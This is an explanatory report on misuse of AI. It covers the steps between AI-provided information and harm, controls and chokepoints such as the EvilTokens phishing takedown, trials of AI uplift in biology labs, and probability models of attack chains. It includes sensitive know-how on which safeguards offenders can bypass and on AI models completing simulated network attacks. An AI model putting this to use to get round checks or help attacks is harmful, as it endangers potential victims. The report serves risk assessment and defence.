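# Points of intervention between AI-provided information and real-world harm

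## What does someone need besides information to cause harm?

Chatbots and other AI systems answer questions, explain how things work, and write messages and computer code. Some people use them to rob or hurt others. Researchers call this misuse, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". But someone has to act on the information to cause harm, and that usually takes things a chatbot cannot provide, such as a chemical, a laboratory, a bank account or another person's help.

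Each of these is a step, meaning something a person must obtain or do before they can use information to cause harm. Most steps bring the person into contact with someone else, such as a supplier, bank clerk or employer, who can check, refuse, record or report. A control is a rule, check or technical measure that makes a step harder, slower or more visible.

### The steps

Access to an AI system means being able to ask it questions and get answers. People often get access through a company's website, where the company can monitor what they ask and close their accounts. They can also use an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

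Skill is the ability to do the work and to notice when it is going wrong. Someone with a good cookbook can still burn dinner because they lack skill. Materials are what the work uses up, such as a baker's flour. Tools, such as an oven or a piece of software, do the work and remain afterwards. Credentials get someone past a guard, a clerk or a computer's access controls, and include passwords, staff badges and licences to buy restricted products. Funds include both money and a way to receive and move it. Coordination with others means finding people, trusting them, and getting them to do their part and keep it secret.

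Few harms need all seven. A forged email takes almost no materials, and a poisoner can work alone. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed reports from the AI Incident Database and found that the routes to harm and the kinds of people involved varied too much for any single approach to prevention to fit them all. The review covered failures of human oversight as well as deliberate attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about misuse, but the same conclusion applies there because controls on materials, for example, can't prevent a fraud that uses none.

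People can also make up for a lack of one resource with more of another. In September 2025, Microsoft seized 338 websites associated with RaccoonO365, a service for stealing usernames and passwords. Its customers had bought a tool instead of learning a skill, and Microsoft (2025) concluded that criminals need not be sophisticated to do widespread harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) presents the same idea schematically, treating what a person can do with AI as a function of three inputs: what the person could do unaided, what the AI system can do, and what outside access is available to the two together. This function is not quantified, and it allows for assistance that makes no difference or makes things worse. Researchers have to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with the internet alone, separately for each task.

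### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain starts with a person gaining the capabilities for some misuse, continues to the harm itself, and ends with the response afterwards. Society can intervene at any of these stages.

Some misuse is feasible only with capabilities other than AI. A design for a new toxin can cause harm only if someone can produce and distribute the toxin. Anderljung and Hazell note that much of the export-control system connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore restricts access to prohibited chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) more than it restricts information. Similarly, someone who uses AI to write political propaganda for social media still needs accounts that look authentic, and a platform can make those scarcer by asking for identification or charging a small subscription fee.

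At the harm stage, controls limit the damage from misuse already under way. A platform might find a fake intimate image of a real person and stop users from sharing it. The response stage covers punishment, compensation and changes to the rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used an early language model to send 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student confessed. Partly as a result, the US government's portal for public comments on federal rules now has tests to screen out automated submissions.

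Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer controls in the later stages, because whoever applies them can see more of the situation. Someone who asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a network may be a criminal or a member of that network's security team, and the AI company often can't tell which. A control that blocks both prevents misuse but also hinders legitimate use, and this trade-off varies a good deal from step to step. Anderljung and Hazell make an exception for harms that would be severe and hard to defend against once they had begun, such as those from chemical weapons, where they want controls on capabilities too.

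### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the sequence more finely, into five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Controls on development and spread change which AI capabilities exist or who has them. The paper focuses more on what society can do if it takes those capabilities as given, and sorts the options by the step at which they act. Society can avoid the harmful use by making it harder or more costly to attempt, defend against it so that an attempt doesn't cause the initial harm, or remedy an initial harm that has already happened by reducing its impact.

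They illustrate this with spear phishing, the sending of deceptive messages tailored to particular recipients. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign government. The company can avoid some attempts by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff, warning them about suspect emails, and limiting access to the most sensitive files to a few people, who each need a colleague's approval to open them. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents that the company planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful to the buyer.

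Punishment is hard to place in any scheme that sorts interventions by stage. A court passes sentence after the crime, but the prospect of a sentence deters people beforehand, so Bernardi and colleagues class punishment as avoidance. Anderljung and Hazell put it in the response stage. The difference matters little as long as one remembers that a penalty deters people only if they expect to suffer it.

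A more useful dividing line is the moment the AI system gives its answer. Upstream controls act on the AI system or on who may use it. Examples are training a model to refuse certain requests and closing a customer's account. Downstream controls act on any step after the answer. (Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* uses "upstream" more loosely, for anything nearer the start of its chain.) A chemical supplier's check on its buyers is a downstream control, even though the Misuse Chain places it in the capabilities stage.

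### A phishing fraud from start to finish

*Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) describes a familiar kind of email, in which the company's finance chief or a supplier appears to ask for payment of an outstanding invoice. The FBI calls this sort of fraud business email compromise, and IC3, its internet crime complaint centre, put losses from it at $3 billion in 2025. AI's share of that is unknown. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time that year, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 of them, with nearly $893 million in losses, across every type of fraud. The true figure could well be higher, because victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote the message that fooled them.

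EvilTokens, a criminal service that Microsoft took offline in September 2026, is a useful case because many different organisations helped stop it. According to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026), it launched in February, and Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations.

The fraudster needs access to an AI system, so the AI company could intervene here. Anderljung and Hazell doubt that a model can reliably refuse to write phishing emails, because these read much like marketing emails. They suggest that the company log suspicious requests, then investigate or restrict customers who keep making them. OpenAI helped Microsoft with the takedown. But EvilTokens used several AI models, and a company that sees only its own customers' requests may see only part of the operation.

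Subscribers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month for a service that supplied both skill and tools. It helped them draft messages and searched stolen inboxes for opportunities to commit fraud. Microsoft told Greig that such a search used to take criminals days or weeks and now took minutes. However, anyone who sells a tool online needs websites and hosting, which courts and internet companies can act against. Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a cybersecurity non-profit for the health sector, obtained a US court's authorisation, and Microsoft then worked with dozens of companies to seize 50 websites and disable 150 more domains. The fraud required almost no materials, so there was no supplier of goods who might have refused a sale.

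The fraudster next needs credentials for a real inbox, and both the email provider and the employer can try to stop the fraudster from getting them. Microsoft (2026) detected about 7.6 billion email phishing threats from April to June of that year. A phishing filter does not have to determine whether AI wrote a message. This helps, because a detector that OpenAI tested in 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Anderljung and Hazell think it may be sounder to look for signs of fraud regardless of who wrote the message, such as a sender's address that closely resembles one in the recipient's contacts. If the message gets through, the remaining safeguards are the employer's training and internal limits on access.

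A fraudster also needs the payment to go through. An employer can require a second person to approve large payments or changes to a supplier's bank details, and a bank can question, hold or refuse a transfer. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) describes an American indictment from November 2026. Prosecutors allege that three men and their associates used AI to imitate executives' voices and faces on calls and persuaded employees to send about $129 million to accounts the group controlled. A court has yet to test the allegations, but if they are true, the money passed through the victims' payment procedures and their banks' checks repeatedly for about two years.

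Anderljung and Hazell observe that the US Fair Credit Billing Act gives financial institutions an incentive to invest in security, because it lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50. The law covers credit cards but not a company's bank transfers, though lawmakers could apply the same principle elsewhere. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which uses AI-written phishing for financial scams as an example, suggests insurance or compensation schemes for people who have already lost money.

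Coordinating with others gives police a chance to intervene, because investigators can trace or question each additional person. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men over EvilTokens on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering, then released them on bail while the investigation continued. Microsoft believes other people also supported the service.

### What a control can do

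A control can prevent a harm, delay it, deter people from trying, or leave a trace. An email filter that deletes a fraudulent message prevents harm. A bank that holds a large payment for a day delays it, which gives the finance department time to confirm the payment with the chief executive.

Deterrence comes in two forms, whose names Bernardi and colleagues borrow from military strategy. Deterrence by denial makes an attempt look too difficult to be worth the trouble, while deterrence by punishment makes the consequences look too unpleasant. A company known for strict payment checks has some deterrence by denial even when nobody is testing the checks.

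A trace can help someone catch the offender later, and the likelihood of getting caught may deter others, but it doesn't protect the first victim. Anderljung and Hazell propose that AI companies make it possible to trace text back to its source when police present a warrant, either by building a hidden statistical pattern into the wording or by keeping a database of what the system has written. They concede that people can get around the hidden pattern and that the database raises privacy concerns. Tracing is attractive because it hardly affects honest users.

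The value of a trace depends on the harm. With fraud, the police can arrest someone after several victims and still protect others. With a chemical attack, the first success may be a catastrophe, and Anderljung and Hazell say that the authorities would ideally act while the attacker was still planning. One measure can also serve several of these purposes. When an employer requires a colleague's signature on a payment as well, the colleague may refuse to sign, which stops the payment. If the colleague does sign, the payment is still delayed, and both names stay on file.

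### Chokepoints and displacement

A control is better placed at a chokepoint, a step that most routes to a harm pass through and that few suppliers or institutions handle. Tycoon 2FA, a service that rented out ready-made phishing tools, was close to a chokepoint for phishing. In March 2026, Microsoft announced that it and its partners had disrupted the service, which it said accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts it was blocking by mid-2025 (Microsoft, 2026).

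Closing a chokepoint may lead to displacement, where offenders blocked from one supplier, method or target move to another. Microsoft's review of the following months offers a partial test. Phishing messages linked to Tycoon 2FA averaged 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025. By June 2026 they had fallen 92%, to 1.2 million, and no other service had grown to a comparable size. This suggests that most of the customers did not move to another service, at least not within four months.

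Microsoft's figures call for caution because the company is reporting on its own operation and the numbers are hard to reconcile. The 62% cannot be a share of the same total as the 7.6 billion threats, because even in its busiest months Tycoon 2FA sent tens of millions of emails, not billions. Phishing emails overall fell only from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June. Meanwhile, fraudulent calls over Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling service, climbed to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. Displacement from email to calls after the takedown could explain only the later part of that rise, if any of it, because the calls had already grown roughly fivefold by the start of 2026, two months before the takedown.

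## Which of these steps does AI make easier?

Most experiments on uplift deal with skill, particularly in biology. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) explain the focus on biology in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Biological weapons start from things that are common in nature, unlike nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials that governments can guard. A beginner's lack of skill is therefore one of the main barriers to making biological weapons. If AI could supply the skill, much of that barrier would disappear without anyone breaking a rule or deceiving a supplier.

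### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In the summer of 2025, a research organisation called Active Site gave 153 people the use of a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. Participants could have no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience.

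Random assignment gave 77 of them access to AI and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. Both groups attempted the same five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants did each one as a separate exercise. Active Site set the goals but did not explain how to reach them, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

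The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start, these were the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in August, towards the end. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain a poor result.

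The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given how hard the tasks were, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

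The results for the separate tasks are a little more informative. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% compared with 62.5%), but that comparison excludes those who dropped out, so it is weaker evidence.

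After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are sound, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between cutting a novice's chance of success by about a quarter and multiplying it by about 2.6. The same model gave an estimate of 1.32 for the three core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the results give some confidence that there was no large effect, and show signs of a modest one.

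AI seems to have been most useful for getting people started. Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 smaller stages, and a larger share of the AI group reached each one except the final stage of assembling DNA.

This evidence concerns skill. Active Site supplied the building, the equipment, the cells and ready-made pieces of DNA, and it paid participants by the hour. A real offender would have to obtain materials, tools, credentials and money. The trial left out those steps, so it did not measure any help AI might give with them, such as planning purchases or filling in an application. Hong and colleagues also warn that their results do not show that a novice could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project.

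### Two smaller studies

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer ("in silico"). The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants worked with AI, others used only the internet, and a group of ten alternated between the two. The models were of roughly the same generation as those in the Active Site trial and included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

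Novices with AI got just over 17% of the answers right, a little more than three times the controls' rate of about 5%, but still got most of them wrong. Their odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 4.16 times the controls', with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This ratio makes the gain in accuracy sound somewhat bigger than it was.

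Still, the questions were hard even for experts. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the benchmarks, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 0.413, compared with 0.310 for experts and 0.104 for novices without AI. So with AI, people with no training could produce answers that used to require it. This doesn't mean they had become as capable as virologists, because the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

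AI showed no benefit on one benchmark, a long virology design problem. Novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left AI with less to find. If so, a good part of AI's advantage elsewhere came from finding and explaining the right source. Missing instructions and some refusals by the models complicate the comparison.

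The third study, by Romero-Severson and colleagues, was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI completed the three-day procedure, compared with one person without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without.

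A difference of one person in five could easily be chance, and the researchers helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the size of the effect. The pilot is more useful for what they saw people do. In an early version, participants used a form of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

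### Why tests and bench work give different answers

On a written test, participants can copy the AI's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the best AI model working alone usually scored higher than novices working with AI, so many participants would have done better to copy what it wrote. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the instructions by hand, notice what happened and describe it well enough for the AI to give useful advice.

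Novices may struggle with that description. Experts usually write the benchmark questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts, while a beginner in the lab may not know which facts are relevant. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show careful technique. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) explains that existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, and may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary lab work. OpenAI's replacement benchmark has 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, but it still tests how an AI interprets evidence and involves no physical lab work.

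Mistakes also set a novice back further in a laboratory than on a test. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how sure they were, and those with AI who said they were completely certain scored only about 0.45 on average. A confident error that would lose one mark on a test can waste a week when an experiment takes several days, and the novice may not discover which step went wrong.

How far anyone can rely on the skill barrier depends mostly on whether novices failed because of poor manual skill or bad advice, since better models can fix the advice but manual skill improves mainly with practice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated this using the conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial. Their team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the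 right components on a computer before assembling them at the bench.

By the new count, only 29 people in the AI group began their last attempt with both the right components and the right method. Twelve of them, or 41%, completed the task. The original count implied a success rate about half as high, which suggested that poor manual skill was the problem. It had found that 56 of the 60 people who requested components had asked for the right ones. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that a good number then used those. In the transcripts, the models had often given incorrect advice.

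This is good evidence that advice was part of the problem, but it doesn't show that manual skill was unimportant, since 17 of those 29 people had a workable plan and still failed. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%. If all 60 had started with a correct plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That would be a substantial improvement, but in only one of the three tasks a person needed to complete.

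Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. No published trial appears to have repeated the laboratory experiment with 2026 models, so the best evidence about novices in the laboratory concerns models more than a year old. The 1.42 estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with today's models, and Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst case.

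### How hard is tacit skill to learn?

People who doubt that AI can help much often point to tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practising or watching someone else. In a laboratory, this might mean recognising unhealthy cells by eye, or suspecting the cause of a failure before any measurement confirms it.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They and their colleagues at SecureBio estimate that a beginner can learn routine manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without. Learning to follow a procedure in the right order and spot common faults takes weeks to months, they estimate, while learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years and learning to diagnose undocumented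 faults takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills, and that security professionals therefore rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience as a safeguard.

Jia and colleagues based their time estimates on their own laboratory experience, so it helps to compare them with the Active Site results. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it difficult. More than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher in less than two months, which fits Jia and colleagues' account well. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. A determined beginner can apparently learn one technique fairly quickly, but combining several is much harder. An offender would have to do that without Active Site's well-stocked laboratory, but could take longer than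 eight weeks.

AI systems are already acquiring some of this know-how. Much of what Jia and colleagues call weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that someone could write down, and perhaps has, but is hard to find. A model trained on many papers and forum posts may be able to supply that judgment, though not muscle memory. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the point where a person, an AI system and a piece of equipment meet would be a promising place for a control. For instance, models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. That control would also hinder students and honest beginners, who ask the same questions.

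### Trials with trained biologists

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise with scientists from Anthropic's November 2026 system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. Participants, including a team of specialists in bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), used Claude Mythos 5.2 to write reports on one of two scenarios. Thirteen of the 16 people on the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 on a rare earths scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that someone working without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports. The corresponding estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days.

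These figures suggest a large time saving for skilled people, but they are opinions and estimates, and the product was a document. The documents were also not very good as plans. According to the card, no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz regards the results as a modest improvement on earlier models and agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's second, higher threshold for biological risk. But he complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what score would have crossed it, and he doubts that this kind of exercise would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

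Anthropic ran a different exercise for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which participants wrote a detailed virology procedure. *Section 2*, an online summary of that card, reports that procedures written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A critical failure is presumably enough to ruin the work, so despite the clear improvement, someone would still have to find and correct several errors. A specialist might manage that, but a novice probably would not know where to look.

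Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its overall assessments in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It judges that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known kind of weapon, but does not replace the rare experts a more ambitious project would need. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards in fields such as biology.

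The available results for OpenAI's models concern what the AI can do alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in that family at the company's High level for biological and chemical risk. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives some of the evidence behind such a rating. It found that on three of four benchmarks of biological knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested. The gap between Zhang and colleagues' results and Active Site's is a reason not to treat scores like these as a direct measure of what a person could do in a laboratory.

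### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics think the laboratory trials recruited the wrong people. A complete beginner is so far from being able to produce anything dangerous that the success rate may stay near zero even with a lot of help, as it did in the Active Site trial. Someone who already has some of the skills might need help only with the rest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. If this is right, a trial with novices would reveal the risk only after AI had already made more experienced people dangerous.

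The usual reply is that novices are by far the largest group. Few specialists have the skill to make a biological weapon. Those who do have generally spent years in institutions where colleagues know them, and hardly any want to hurt anyone. If AI gave even a small fraction of everyone else a realistic chance of making one, the number of people able to cause harm could grow many times over. Zhang and colleagues raise this concern when they warn that more people are gaining access to rare knowledge.

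Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them, but people with some training are numerous too. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone. Graduates like these have some of an expert's ability to catch mistakes, and the laboratory trials provide little evidence about them. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped participants grow cells. But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice, so the participants' experience varied too little to settle the question. A trial with recent graduates and current models would be more informative than another one with beginners.

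Danger does not necessarily rise in proportion to uplift, because a person with more skill still needs everything else required to cause harm. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

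### Physical and digital harms

With physical harms, AI mostly helps with the part of skill that involves finding information, understanding it and planning. The person still has to obtain materials and equipment and do the work by hand. Automation could weaken this limit. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol included writing code to operate a laboratory robot, and as more laboratories accept customers' instructions over the internet, people can have some of the manual work done remotely. The equipment's owner could still ask what the work was for.

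Digital harms require no laboratory work. A phishing message or a piece of malicious code is text, so AI can complete that step by writing it, and no manual skill is needed. AI agents can also operate software, which lets them carry out several steps in a row. Customers of EvilTokens, for example, didn't have to learn how to search a stolen inbox, because the service did it for them. AI can also help with credentials in a way that it can't help with chemicals. By imitating a face and voice, as in the alleged fraud with fake executives, it can give a fraudster the authority of someone whom employees are used to obeying.

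The companies' own risk ratings are consistent with this. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety framework (OpenAI, 2026). Two months earlier, the company had rated GPT-5.6 as High. A novice who uses such a model to attack a computer network may need to understand very little of what the model does.

An agent that can write an invoice, send it and answer the accountant's questions still can't make the employer or the bank let the payment through.

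## How can one work out where a control helps most?

A fraudster with a flawless fake invoice still fails if the bank holds the payment. Researchers represent this with a risk chain, a model in which a person must pass every step in a series to cause harm. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) sets out a simple version for biological attacks that runs from a person's intention to the attack itself. Its arithmetic works just as well for fraud or hacking.

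### Multiplying the steps

In this model, the chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of passing each step. Suppose, for illustration, that causing a harm takes five steps and that a person has a 50% chance of passing each one. The chance of success is then about 3%. If AI makes one step certain, the chance of success doubles to about 6%. A control that cuts the chance of passing one of the other four steps from 50% to 25% brings it back to about 3%.

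| Situation | Chance of passing each step | Chance of passing all five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI and no new control | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | about 3% |
| AI makes one step certain | 100%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | about 6% |
| A control also halves another step | 100%, 25%, 50%, 50%, 50% | about 3% |
| The same control, but an unchecked supplier remains | 100%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | about 6% |

The last row applies if every offender finds the unchecked supplier. If only half do, the average is about 4.7%, so the control still has some effect.

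A control on one route helps less when a second route leads past the same step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intruder who can enter a network either by phishing or through a software flaw, and so fails only if both methods fail. If each method works half the time, independently of the other, the intruder gets in 75% of the time. Blocking phishing completely would lower that only to 50%. Chokepoints are valuable because most offenders have no other route past them.

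Halving the chance of passing any one required step halves the overall chance of harm, wherever the step comes in the chain and however hard it was to begin with. The best place for a control therefore depends on how far the control can lower the chance of passing, how easily people can get round it, and how much it burdens everyone else.

### How many people try, and how able they are

If ten people make independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. If each has a 6% chance, it is about 46%. AI could also increase the number of attempts. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about modelling cyberattacks, counts attackers separately from attempts per attacker, because AI might bring in new people or let existing ones attack more often. Arresting a few prolific criminals would help a lot if existing attackers were attacking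 more often, but very little if AI were bringing in new ones.

People also differ in ability. Sandberg and Nelson give each person or group a level of power, and assume that there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest to close to one for the strongest. In their model, an attack that requires many steps would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

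An example with invented numbers shows why. If 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any step, and one strong actor has a 90% chance, then over five steps the weak actors together can expect 0.01 successes and the strong one 0.59. If an AI system makes three of those steps certain for everyone, the weak actors can expect ten successes and the strong one 0.81. Police who had been watching a handful of capable groups would then miss the people behind most of the expected successes.

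Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts estimates into a model of this kind for epidemics started deliberately by one person or a very small group. The model includes how many people have each level of training, what share of them could make a virus, whether anyone would stop them, how many would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. In one scenario, an AI system helps with planning and raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The number of people capable of an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises less because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than people with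 a doctorate in laboratory biology.

### Checks that fail together

Multiplying probabilities can also help defenders. Suppose a dishonest buyer has to pass three checks, each of which misses 10% of such buyers. If the checks fail independently, only 0.1% of dishonest buyers pass all three. But if all three checks rely on the same false document, a forgery good enough to pass one will pass the others. Then 10% get through, a hundred times as many, and two of the checks add work without stopping anyone else.

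Most real cases probably lie in between. If the later checks each miss half of the buyers who have already got past an earlier check, 2.5% get through. The number to multiply by is the chance that a check misses a buyer whom the earlier checks also missed, which may be much higher than its ordinary miss rate. Anterola and colleagues define the steps of a cyberattack in this conditional way, but acknowledge that their estimates ignore correlation between the stages.

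Differences in ability also make failures cluster. In the earlier example, people pass each of five steps 50% of the time on average. If half of them are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and pass each step 10% of the time, about 30% of all attempts succeed instead of 3%, and nearly all the successes come from the skilled group. Multiplying the average pass rates would therefore underestimate the danger tenfold.

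Additional checks are most useful when they rely on different evidence. A supplier might phone the buyer's employer on a number it found itself, while the bank checks where the money came from. A buyer would need two separate deceptions to get past both checks.

### Does the hardest step limit everything?

Sandberg and Nelson found that when steps differ in difficulty, the most difficult one is the main limit on what people can do. Help from AI with the other steps can still matter, though. Suppose the hardest step has a 1% chance of success and four others have a 50% chance each, so the chance of completing all five is about 0.06%. If AI made the four easier steps certain, the overall chance would rise 16-fold to 1%, and it could go no higher unless the hardest step became easier. Among 1,000 attempts, the expected number of successes would rise from less than one to ten.

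Whether that matters depends on how hard the hardest step is. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in developing a new, self-spreading biological agent is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. On this account, AI would not help much, because the obstacle is a shortage of real-world data. Montague concludes that only well-resourced groups that intend harm could succeed, and would rather have intelligence agencies look for these groups' large research programmes than restrict what many people can obtain.

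If Montague's figures are right, the risk from small groups would remain tiny even after a sixteenfold gain elsewhere. But Montague derived the figures from theory because measurements are lacking, and the argument concerns new agents with extremely severe consequences. Someone content to do less damage might not face that step at all.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues use Sandberg and Nelson's model to argue the other side. They judge that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, which would in effect shorten the chain. They are right that a tool can increase the risk without helping with every step. But their ratings are subjective and don't measure how much easier any step becomes, so they can't show whether the increase in risk would be large.

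In some chains no single step matters most, and small gains at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole chain. Anterola and colleagues report tests in which AI models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model released before 2026 completed it. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. If all 32 steps were equally hard, those results would mean passing each step about 95% and 98% of the time, so an improvement of about three percentage points per step would have tripled the rate of complete success.

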